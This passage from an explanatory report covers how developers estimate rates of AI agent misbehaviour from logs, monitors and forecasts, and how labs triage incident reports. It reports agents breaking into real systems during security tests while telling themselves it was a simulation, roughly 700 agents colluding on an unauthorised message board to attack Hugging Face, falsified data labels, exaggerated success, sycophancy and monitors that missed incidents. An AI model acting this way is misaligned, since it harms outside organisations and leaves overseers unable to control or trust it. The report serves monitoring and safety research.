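These numbers measure distress among users, not failures by the model. To know how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress, we would need to divide the number of bad responses by the number of conversations that show distress. OpenAI says that an update reduced undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by about 65%, but this is a relative change, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

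### Searching the logs

Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so developers search them in stages. A fast filter, such as a text search for deletion commands, discards most of the transcripts. It should let through anything remotely suspicious, because the later stages don't check what it discards. A language model then grades the remaining transcripts, and people read the ones it flags. The developer also has to estimate how many real cases the search missed.

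Anthropic's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems shows the risk of looking too narrowly. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

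Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training, including many tests unrelated to security. None came from customers. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, kept 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed all of these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

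The search found all four incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. The Wilson interval for 4 of 4 runs from 51% to 100%, so the search could still miss nearly half of such incidents. The same partner built all four exercises, so an incident in a different kind of environment might be harder to find.

The rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The four incidents involved seven runs, which is 1 in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts in the wide search. Six of those runs were among the 141,000 transcripts in the July search, or about 1 in 23,500. The July rate is more informative about what Claude does in a security test with an open connection, because most transcripts in the wide search did not put it in that situation.

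### Why most flags can be wrong

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions it leaves unflagged. When a behaviour is very rare, nearly all the sessions a grader flags can be harmless, even if its sensitivity and specificity are both very high.

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 of 100,000 sessions, and the grader has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%. The table shows the results for 10 million sessions.

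| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | 100 | 99 |
| Without the behaviour | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only 99 of about 10,099 flags are correct, or 1%. In general:

P(behaviour | flag) = rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − c))

Here r is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. A developer that counted every flag as a failure would report a rate of about 1 in 990, a hundred times the true rate. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its distress figures. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

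The developer could subtract the expected false alarms, but would need to know the specificity extremely precisely. If it believed the specificity was 99.91% when it was actually 99.9%, the corrected rate would still be about eleven times too high. Having people read a random sample of the flagged sessions is much safer. In a sample of 1,000 flags, they would find about ten real cases, which implies about 100 in total.

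Adding a second grader can reduce the number of flags to read if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the second will keep 98 of the real cases and only ten of the false alarms, so about 91% of the flags will be correct. But if it repeats half of the first grader's false alarms, about 5,000 will remain, and only 2% of the flags will be correct. Two copies of the same model with similar instructions may well make the same mistakes.

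Human checks are imperfect too. When mental health clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. People should agree more often on whether an agent deleted a database, but they may still disagree on whether the user had permitted it.

### Estimating what the search missed

One way to measure a search's sensitivity is to plant known cases in the logs and count how many it finds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, describes such a test. Anthropic runs automated monitors over its staff's use of its models. For one monitor, a second stage discards 95% of the flags and summarises the most concerning ones for researchers, who read about 50 transcripts a week. When the company added five transcripts of deliberate misbehaviour to a day's traffic, the second stage brought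 four to the researchers' attention.

Finding four out of five known cases suggests that a search has a sensitivity of 80%, but the Wilson interval is 38% to 96%. If a search with this sensitivity found eight real cases, the true number could be between about 8 and 21.

A search that is good at finding one behaviour may miss another. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters. The monitors flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it concentrated on more dangerous misbehaviour. Anyone who used its results to count accidental deletions would have missed both.

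Developers can also test a new monitor on old incidents. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the security incident that worried the company most, which involved Mythos 5, but caught the others. Such tests can only include incidents that somebody has already noticed, so they may overestimate how well a monitor finds new ones.

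Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions avoids that bias but is very inefficient for rare behaviour. If people read 10,000 unflagged sessions and find no cases, there could still be up to about 3,000 missed cases in 10 million sessions, by the rule of three.

Comparing two independent searches is often a more practical way to estimate the total. Suppose user complaints reveal 20 deletions, a log search finds 15, and 12 appear in both. The log search found 60% of the deletions users complained about (12 of 20). If it found the same share of all deletions, the true total is about 25 (15/0.6). The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same dramatic cases and miss less noticeable ones.

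### Published rates of misbehaviour

Developers have begun to publish rates for agents, but these rates measure very different things. *Alignment Risk Update* reports that Anthropic's first-stage monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of the internal traffic they covered. The flags were unconfirmed, and the rate varied with the monitor. One monitor flagged 0.3% during early internal use of Mythos Preview, and a later version that reasoned before classifying the traffic flagged 1%. The traffic may have changed, but the change of monitor could also explain the entire increase.

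The digest *Reckless Agentic Behavior* cites much lower figures from the system card for Mythos Preview. Monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. If each session has 100 completions and each affected session contains one violation, a rate of 0.01% of completions means that 1% of sessions are affected.

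OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on coding agents used inside OpenAI. The figures come from replaying 54,218 tasks that staff had given to Codex. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new final turn for each task with simulated tools, and a monitor rated each turn for severity. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

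The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or higher. The Wilson intervals are 0.045% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.107% to 0.169% for Sol, so the difference in flags is very unlikely to be due to chance. The true rates are less certain. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless turns, about 27 of each model's flags would be false. Astra would then have about seven real cases and Sol about 46, which is more than six times as many, whereas Sol has only about twice as many flags.

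Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so this suspicion might explain why Astra behaved better. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown these signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Those tasks therefore don't explain the improvement, although Astra might have behaved better in others because it suspected a test without showing it in its reasoning.

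The severity threshold matters as much as the denominator. The monitor gave 13.62% of Astra's turns a rating of 1 or 2, for example for exaggerating success, so someone could quote the rate of misaligned behaviour in the same data as either 0.06% or nearly 14%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models. They tracked behaviours including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 live conversations, or about 1 in 2,800.

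| Behaviour | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages | Users' distress in live ChatGPT traffic |
| Calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 0.035% of conversations | A model grader's labels on live ChatGPT traffic |
| Severe misalignment by GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.063% of tasks | A monitor's flags on replayed coding tasks |
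| Any concerning behaviour in staff's use of Anthropic's models (Anthropic) | 0.3% to 1.2% of monitored traffic | Unconfirmed first-stage flags |
| Getting around restrictions by Mythos Preview (*Reckless Agentic Behavior*) | Under 0.01% of completions | Results of Anthropic's monitoring |

Comparing two models on the same tasks and under the same monitor, as with Astra and Sol, is more useful than ranking all of these models by their rates. Such a ranking would be meaningless because the rate in each row measures something different.

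A model's rate of misbehaviour can change from week to week. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. A rise in failures after a new release is therefore weak evidence against the new model unless the rise is larger than the usual weekly changes.

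### What the logs leave out

Privacy rules keep many sessions out of these counts. Williams and colleagues sampled only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, all API and Codex traffic, and conversations with attached files. An incident like the one at PocketOS, where a coding agent reached a company's servers, would not appear in this sample.

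The excluded sessions may also have a higher failure rate than the rest. Suppose a developer can search 60% of its sessions and finds a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the rate in the other 40% is ten times as high, the overall rate is 4.6 in 100,000. Searching more of the sessions the developer can access would not reveal that its estimate is too low.

Developers may also monitor only a sample of the sessions they keep. One monitor in *Alignment Risk Update* covered 25% of the steps where common internal agents took actions, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic with signs of tool use. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog, Anthropic's August risk report still gives a figure of 25% for such actions in common coding agents.

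Sampling 25% of steps can work quite well for long sessions, because the monitor also sees what came before each sampled step. If the behaviour occurs in ten steps of a session, the monitor has a 94% chance of sampling at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Sampling 0.2% of separate requests works much less well. If the behaviour occurred in 100 requests, the monitor would have an 82% chance of missing them all (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), and each case it did see would represent about 500 cases across all requests.

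Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that turned off both a safety filter on chats with contractors and the record of what the filter would have flagged. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people.

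Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could check them with a later model, Claude Sonnet 5. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. After setting aside chats by people whose job was to test the safeguards, staff checked the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that had given anyone actionable help. Without the transcripts, the company would have had an empty record of flags, which could easily be mistaken for a year without problems.

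Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi doubts Anthropic's argument that monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model, because the company noticed the July incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a review.

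That is a good reason not to treat a lack of alarms as evidence about sessions nobody searched. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. According to *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI now monitors all sessions in which Astra uses tools, including customers' sessions.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Developers can measure a failure by searching logs only after it has started to happen. Before release, they have to rely on tests, which are often too small to show rare failures. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task set by the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84).

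In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. They measure each test input's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the failure, either from token probabilities or by running the input many times. An input that fails once in 500 runs will usually look safe in a single run, but its elicitation probability is a warning that similar inputs may fail more often.

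If a deployment uses n inputs once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose 999 inputs each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, and one more has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one of them elicits it is 30.07%, nearly all of it from that one input. When inputs vary this much, the total risk depends mostly on the largest elicitation probability. A bigger deployment will tend to include riskier inputs than any in the test, so the largest probability tends to grow with the number of inputs.

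Model A from the first section is an exception. It has a 0.1% risk of failure in every session, so 1,000 sessions have a 63% chance of at least one failure even though none is especially risky. Jones and colleagues also found cases where the total risk was high even though no single input failed often.

To forecast how the largest probability grows, they first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

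ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and puts very small probabilities on a more manageable scale. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, then for many kinds of data:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The number a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Among n inputs, we expect about one to score above the level that only a share 1/n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving gives that level:

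ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting the score back into a probability p(n) gives a power law:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. For a simplified example with two points, suppose a test of 1,000 inputs shows that 1 input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. When the number of inputs rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. They assume that it falls by another third with each further tenfold rise.

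| Number of inputs | −log p(n) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest input, roughly | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% | Forecast |

If the same curve describes all the inputs, a developer that runs each of the 1,000 test inputs once has a 93% chance of seeing no failures. A deployment with 100,000 inputs would produce about seven failures, and the riskiest 1% of inputs would cause nearly three quarters of them.

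### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from up to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with what happened in sets of up to 90,000. The largest extrapolation was 900-fold, from 100 requests to 90,000.

Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were. The method gave too low a figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

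The study also forecast whether system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Its forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the average error was 14 points for questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in these cases because the test itself has shown no problem.

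With an error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. That may be accurate enough to tell a developer that some inputs will probably cause failures after release, but not to promise customers a particular rate. The estimates also depend heavily on chance, because they are based on the ten riskiest inputs in one test.

Every forecast assumed that the tested inputs came from the same distribution as the deployed ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, but the method could fail. Model B fails only in the 0.1% of sessions with a folder junction. A test of 1,000 random sessions has a 37% chance of including none of these, and a test set up without folder junctions will never include one. Without such a session, every elicitation probability in the test would be zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. The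 deployed inputs may also differ because people use a new model for jobs they never gave the old one, or change their requests to get around its refusals.

Some evidence from ChatGPT suggests that ordinary changes in use may not affect forecasts of a behaviour's frequency much. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues reported on OpenAI's production evaluations, which replay old conversations with a new model. They forecast that calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause of the error was a mismatch between the replay software and the live product. With a perfect replay environment, using the previous model's conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

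However, those conversations came from successive versions of the same chat product, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when a company first connects a chatbot to its production servers. Replaying a sample can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a representative sample of 1 million.

Outside researchers can't see private logs, but they can try the same approach with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but WildChat contains none of the long tool-using sessions in which an agent might delete a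 database.

Another obstacle for agents is the amount of simulation needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Running 1,000 sessions 100 times each would mean simulating 100,000 sessions, some of them hours long. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that seem unlikely to be among the riskiest, which would avoid much of this work.

### Sampling rare behaviour directly

Besides forecasting how often a failure will happen, a developer may want a few hundred examples of it, to see which actions the agent takes or to test a monitor. Collecting them by ordinary sampling is expensive, since 500 examples of a one-in-100,000 behaviour take about 50 million runs.

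The developer needs a sampler that produces the behaviour often while keeping its different forms in their natural proportions. Telling the model to misbehave may not preserve those proportions. An instruction to delete the database would produce many deletions, but they might look nothing like the ones that follow a credential error in normal use.

Such a sampler could also estimate the original failure rate, by a technique called importance sampling. Each failure counts in proportion to how much more likely the sampler was to produce that transcript than the original model:

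P(behaviour) = average of [ 1(y shows the behaviour) × p(y) / q(y) ]

Here y is a transcript drawn from the sampler, 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and p(y) and q(y) are the transcript's probabilities under the original model and the sampler, respectively. A failing transcript that is 1,000 times as likely under the sampler as under the original model counts as a thousandth of a failure. But if the sampler almost never produces one common form of the failure, the estimate will usually omit that form and be too low.

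In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods build such samplers. They used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts. They chose 21 combinations of a prompt and a behaviour, such as swearing or switching to Chinese, where the behaviour's probability ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They already had hundreds of genuine examples of each, so they could check the samplers' output against them.

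A sampler had to produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time and use at most twice as much compute per response as the original model. Xun and colleagues then measured coverage, which is poor if the sampler rarely produces some of the genuine examples, and realism, which is poor if it often produces examples that the original model would be very unlikely to produce.

No method both used little compute and closely matched the natural distribution. Writing special system prompts or adjusting the model's internal activity took little compute, but the results stopped improving much after about 100,000 runs and remained far from the natural distribution. Results from training a copy of the model on genuine examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but finding those examples requires the mass sampling that the method was supposed to avoid. More elaborate training methods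 from earlier research were generally no more efficient, and most failed on the rarest behaviours because they found too few examples to learn from.

These cases were easy because each response was at most 50 tokens long and a simple text search could recognise the behaviour without error. Xun and colleagues expect methods that do poorly here to struggle in harder settings. Developers therefore still have no efficient way to collect representative examples of a very rare failure in long agent sessions, where one run may take hours and a grader can mistake a permitted deletion for an unauthorised one.

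## How laboratories, researchers and regulators sort incident reports

A laboratory usually has to respond to a report before anyone knows how often the failure occurs. Reruns and log searches can take weeks, and the agent may be working for other customers in the meantime. The laboratory therefore has to decide early which reports to investigate and what to restrict during the investigation.

### From intake to a published finding

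The simplest reports are user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a thumbs-down in ChatGPT as usually meaning that something went wrong, but the rating alone doesn't identify the problem.

California's advanced AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let developers and the public report critical safety incidents. According to the text of the law on the legal site CounselStack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough to open a case, but an investigator would also need the transcript and the exact model version to try to reproduce the incident.

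Some companies also pay outsiders who find security flaws. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists such bounties and secure reporting channels among its security measures. Bounties work best for flaws the finder can reproduce. A customer whose agent once deleted a database may be unable to reproduce the deletion, so a form for reporting behaviour should accept a saved transcript in place of a repeat demonstration.

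The next step is an initial severity rating. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it prioritizes reviews by the type and severity of impact on outsiders, and rates spam-like activity lower. It gave no thresholds and said the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

The later steps are best documented for the security-test incidents at Anthropic. The dates up to July 30 come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

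| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Began searching its test transcripts and stopped all its security tests |
| July 24 | Finished identifying three incidents |
| July 27 | Contacted its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
| July 30 | Published its first account |
| August | Found a fourth incident |
| September | Published the results of its replays and a new verdict |

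Anthropic stopped the tests before it had reproduced anything or identified a cause. This was sensible, because the tests could have harmed more outsiders and pausing them had only minor drawbacks by comparison. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so waiting for complaints would have been a poor way to detect the intrusions.

These public accounts cover only cases that turned out to be serious. Outsiders don't know how many reports a laboratory receives, how many it tries to reproduce, or when it stops trying. A laboratory that can't reproduce a failure should record the report as "not reproduced", with the number of reruns, and keep the transcript. If it marks the report as false, staff may not connect it with a similar report months later.

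### Rating severity and frequency separately

Suppose a coding agent runs 200,000 sessions a week in which it can delete data. In the past five weeks, it deleted one customer's database and backups, causing a $500,000 loss, and twenty reruns have not reproduced the deletion. The agent also writes dates in the wrong format in one session out of twenty, and each error costs about 20 cents of someone's time to correct.

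The expected harm per week is:

expected harm = sessions per week × probability of failure × harm per failure

| | Deleted database | Wrong date format |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability per session | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 |
| Expected failures per week | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| Harm per failure | $500,000 | $0.20 |
| Expected harm per week | $100,000 | $2,000 |

The estimate of one deletion per million sessions is very uncertain, and may well be too high because it counts the original incident. But the developer can decide whether to make users confirm every deletion without knowing the rate precisely. Suppose that confirmation would prevent these losses and cost $2,000 a week in wasted time. The step would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every 250 weeks, or one in 50 million sessions. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 150 million reruns without a failure, so twenty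 clean reruns are no reason to delay the step.

The date error is a stable tendency that anyone can reproduce, but it can wait for the next release.

Multiplying the two ratings into a single score would hide this difference. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $500,000 and a 5% chance of losing $10 both cost 50 cents per session on average, but a small company can absorb a $10 loss and might not survive a $500,000 one. Severity is also often fairly clear on the first day, while reruns and log searches can change the estimated frequency a great deal.

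Severity ratings should include harm that could easily have happened. The UK AISI incident would get a very low rating if only actual damage counted, because a human reviewer refused the malicious code. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) instead rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits and by what it did to avoid detection. These scales don't measure damage or frequency, so they would need to be used alongside ratings that do. The PocketOS agent, for example, caused great damage but readily admitted it.

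### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

Before OpenAI released the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

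Testing the model on more users would probably not have revealed its sycophancy, because OpenAI judged these trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers people preferred. People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could raise those scores. The update had also added users' ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

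OpenAI acted before it fully understood the cause. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday the company had concluded from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The behaviour was common and therefore easy to reproduce, but the company had underestimated how serious it was, partly because testers' concerns had focused on tone and style. It later recognised that a model that validates people's doubts or urges impulsive actions can also endanger their mental health.

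OpenAI now says it will block a launch over testers' concerns even when user trials look good. It is hard to know how often this will be the right decision. OpenAI described testers' unease about one launch because that launch had failed, and testers may have felt just as uneasy before updates that caused no trouble. The company could check by recording every concern before each launch and comparing these records with the complaints that follow.

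### Anthropic's changed verdict

In its July account, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described real systems as part of a simulation.

The same account contained evidence against this verdict. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but carried on. Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but treated the models' mistaken beliefs as the main explanation.

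In September, after replaying the incidents, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness (a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task). The company regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The new monitors that missed the Mythos 5 incident made a similar mistake, because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

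Anthropic's first assessment also relied on a chance event, the research model's decision to stop. Anthropic cited that decision as one reason for "cautious optimism" and suggested that more advanced models might respond better, though it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Replays later showed that the model usually carried on from that point.

Anthropic attributes the limits of its early analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. It had begun its search two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Quick disclosure has benefits, but a company can publish the facts while leaving the cause open. OpenAI presented its early findings as preliminary in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* and promised more details when the investigation was complete.

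Other organisations may repeat an early explanation. In the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the unauthorised access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That is partly right, since Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated. The September verdict mainly changed the remedy. Closing the internet connection would have been enough to fix a purely operational failure, but Anthropic also added tests for reckless and biased behaviour and expanded its alignment training.

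### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Outside investigators can check a company's account if they have enough access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. It later asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

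METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an inquiry by three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. The inquiry did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, what the agents might have done in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

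The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, as well as about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way cannot show what share of agents joined the attack, because it leaves out many that did not. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, whether or not they had attacked. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

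Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The same model had produced about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but warn that they probably missed some errors.

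The other 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack. They could explain much of what had happened, but they could not replay the attack with that model or estimate how likely it was to do it again. OpenAI could have given them supervised access to an isolated copy.

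METR took no payment but let OpenAI redact non-public information, and reported that it had mentioned every important redaction. It also acknowledged making some drafting decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to the investigation's narrow scope and to OpenAI's influence. One argued that it was not independent at all, while another considered it much better than having only the company's own report. The strongest objection is to the scope, because the investigation excluded the questions that matter most for predicting another attack.

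### Why 700 agents are not 700 observations

The 700 agents shared passwords, discoveries and assignments, so the investigators could not treat their attacks as 700 independent decisions, which would have been very strong evidence of a tendency. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files and another confirmed it. Nearly all the agents were also copies of one model, working on a test in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible.

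A standard formula shows how much such connections reduce the information in a sample:

effective number of observations = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, which is 0 if the decisions are independent and 1 if the agents always do the same thing. With 700 agents, a correlation of 0.01 leaves about 88 effective observations, 0.1 leaves about ten, and 0.5 leaves two. Estimating the correlation would require several message boards with no contact between them, so one board is not enough.

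If the correlation was 0.1 and the share that attacked was 90%, the Wilson interval with ten effective observations runs from 60% to 98%. This interval applies only to agents that had already found a board like this one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and at most a few percent of them took part in the attack.

The number of agents is more useful for rating severity, because 700 cooperating agents can do more damage than one. The best evidence about recurrence is how the boards began. Agents were already using one board on June 26, and OpenAI erased it on July 6 when replacing the software they had used to communicate. Two days later, new agents set up another board. About five hours after that, an agent unaware of the new board started the one used in the attack. These separate starts suggest a stable tendency to communicate without permission, at least in similar tests.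 They are much weaker evidence of a tendency to attack other companies.

### What public databases count

Public databases have to sort incidents without access to private logs. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors combine reports of the same event. Its entry on the UK AISI tests, *Incident 1633* (2026), links to four reports and names the responsible editor. The entry uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", so it is better read as a guide to the evidence than as confirmation.

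One entry can cover many failures. Incident 1633, for example, includes 19 actions from ten runs. The database also groups similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" under the first reported incident. The number of entries is therefore closer to a count of distinct events that became public than to a count of failures.

Finding similar cases still requires human judgement. For Incident 1633, the database's automatic text comparison returned one case in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant and another of defamation by autocomplete. The database's editors chose a much closer match, in which a Meta model reportedly exploited a real service during a security test.

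The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has studied more than 183,000 publicly available transcripts. Reading transcripts can reveal failures that no journalist has covered, and it lets researchers check what the model wrote. But people choose which sessions to publish, and they are more likely to publish those in which something strange happened. The share of public transcripts that contain a failure is therefore not the base rate of failure across all sessions, and searching more public transcripts would not correct this bias.

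Growth in reports is also different from growth in the failure rate:

number of reports = sessions × failure rate × share of failures that people report

In this invented example, people use agents more and become more likely to report a failure:

| | First half of the year | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 25 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 2,500 |
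| Share reported | 2% | 4% |
| Reports | 20 | 100 |

Reports rise fivefold, from 20 to 100, although the agents are no more likely to fail. Even if the failure rate had halved, reports would have risen to 50. Dividing reports by the number of sessions would correct for greater use, but not for a change in what people report.

Searches can also turn up several old incidents at once. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August. A chart based on publication dates would place it in September and make the summer look more dangerous than it was.

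### What the law requires

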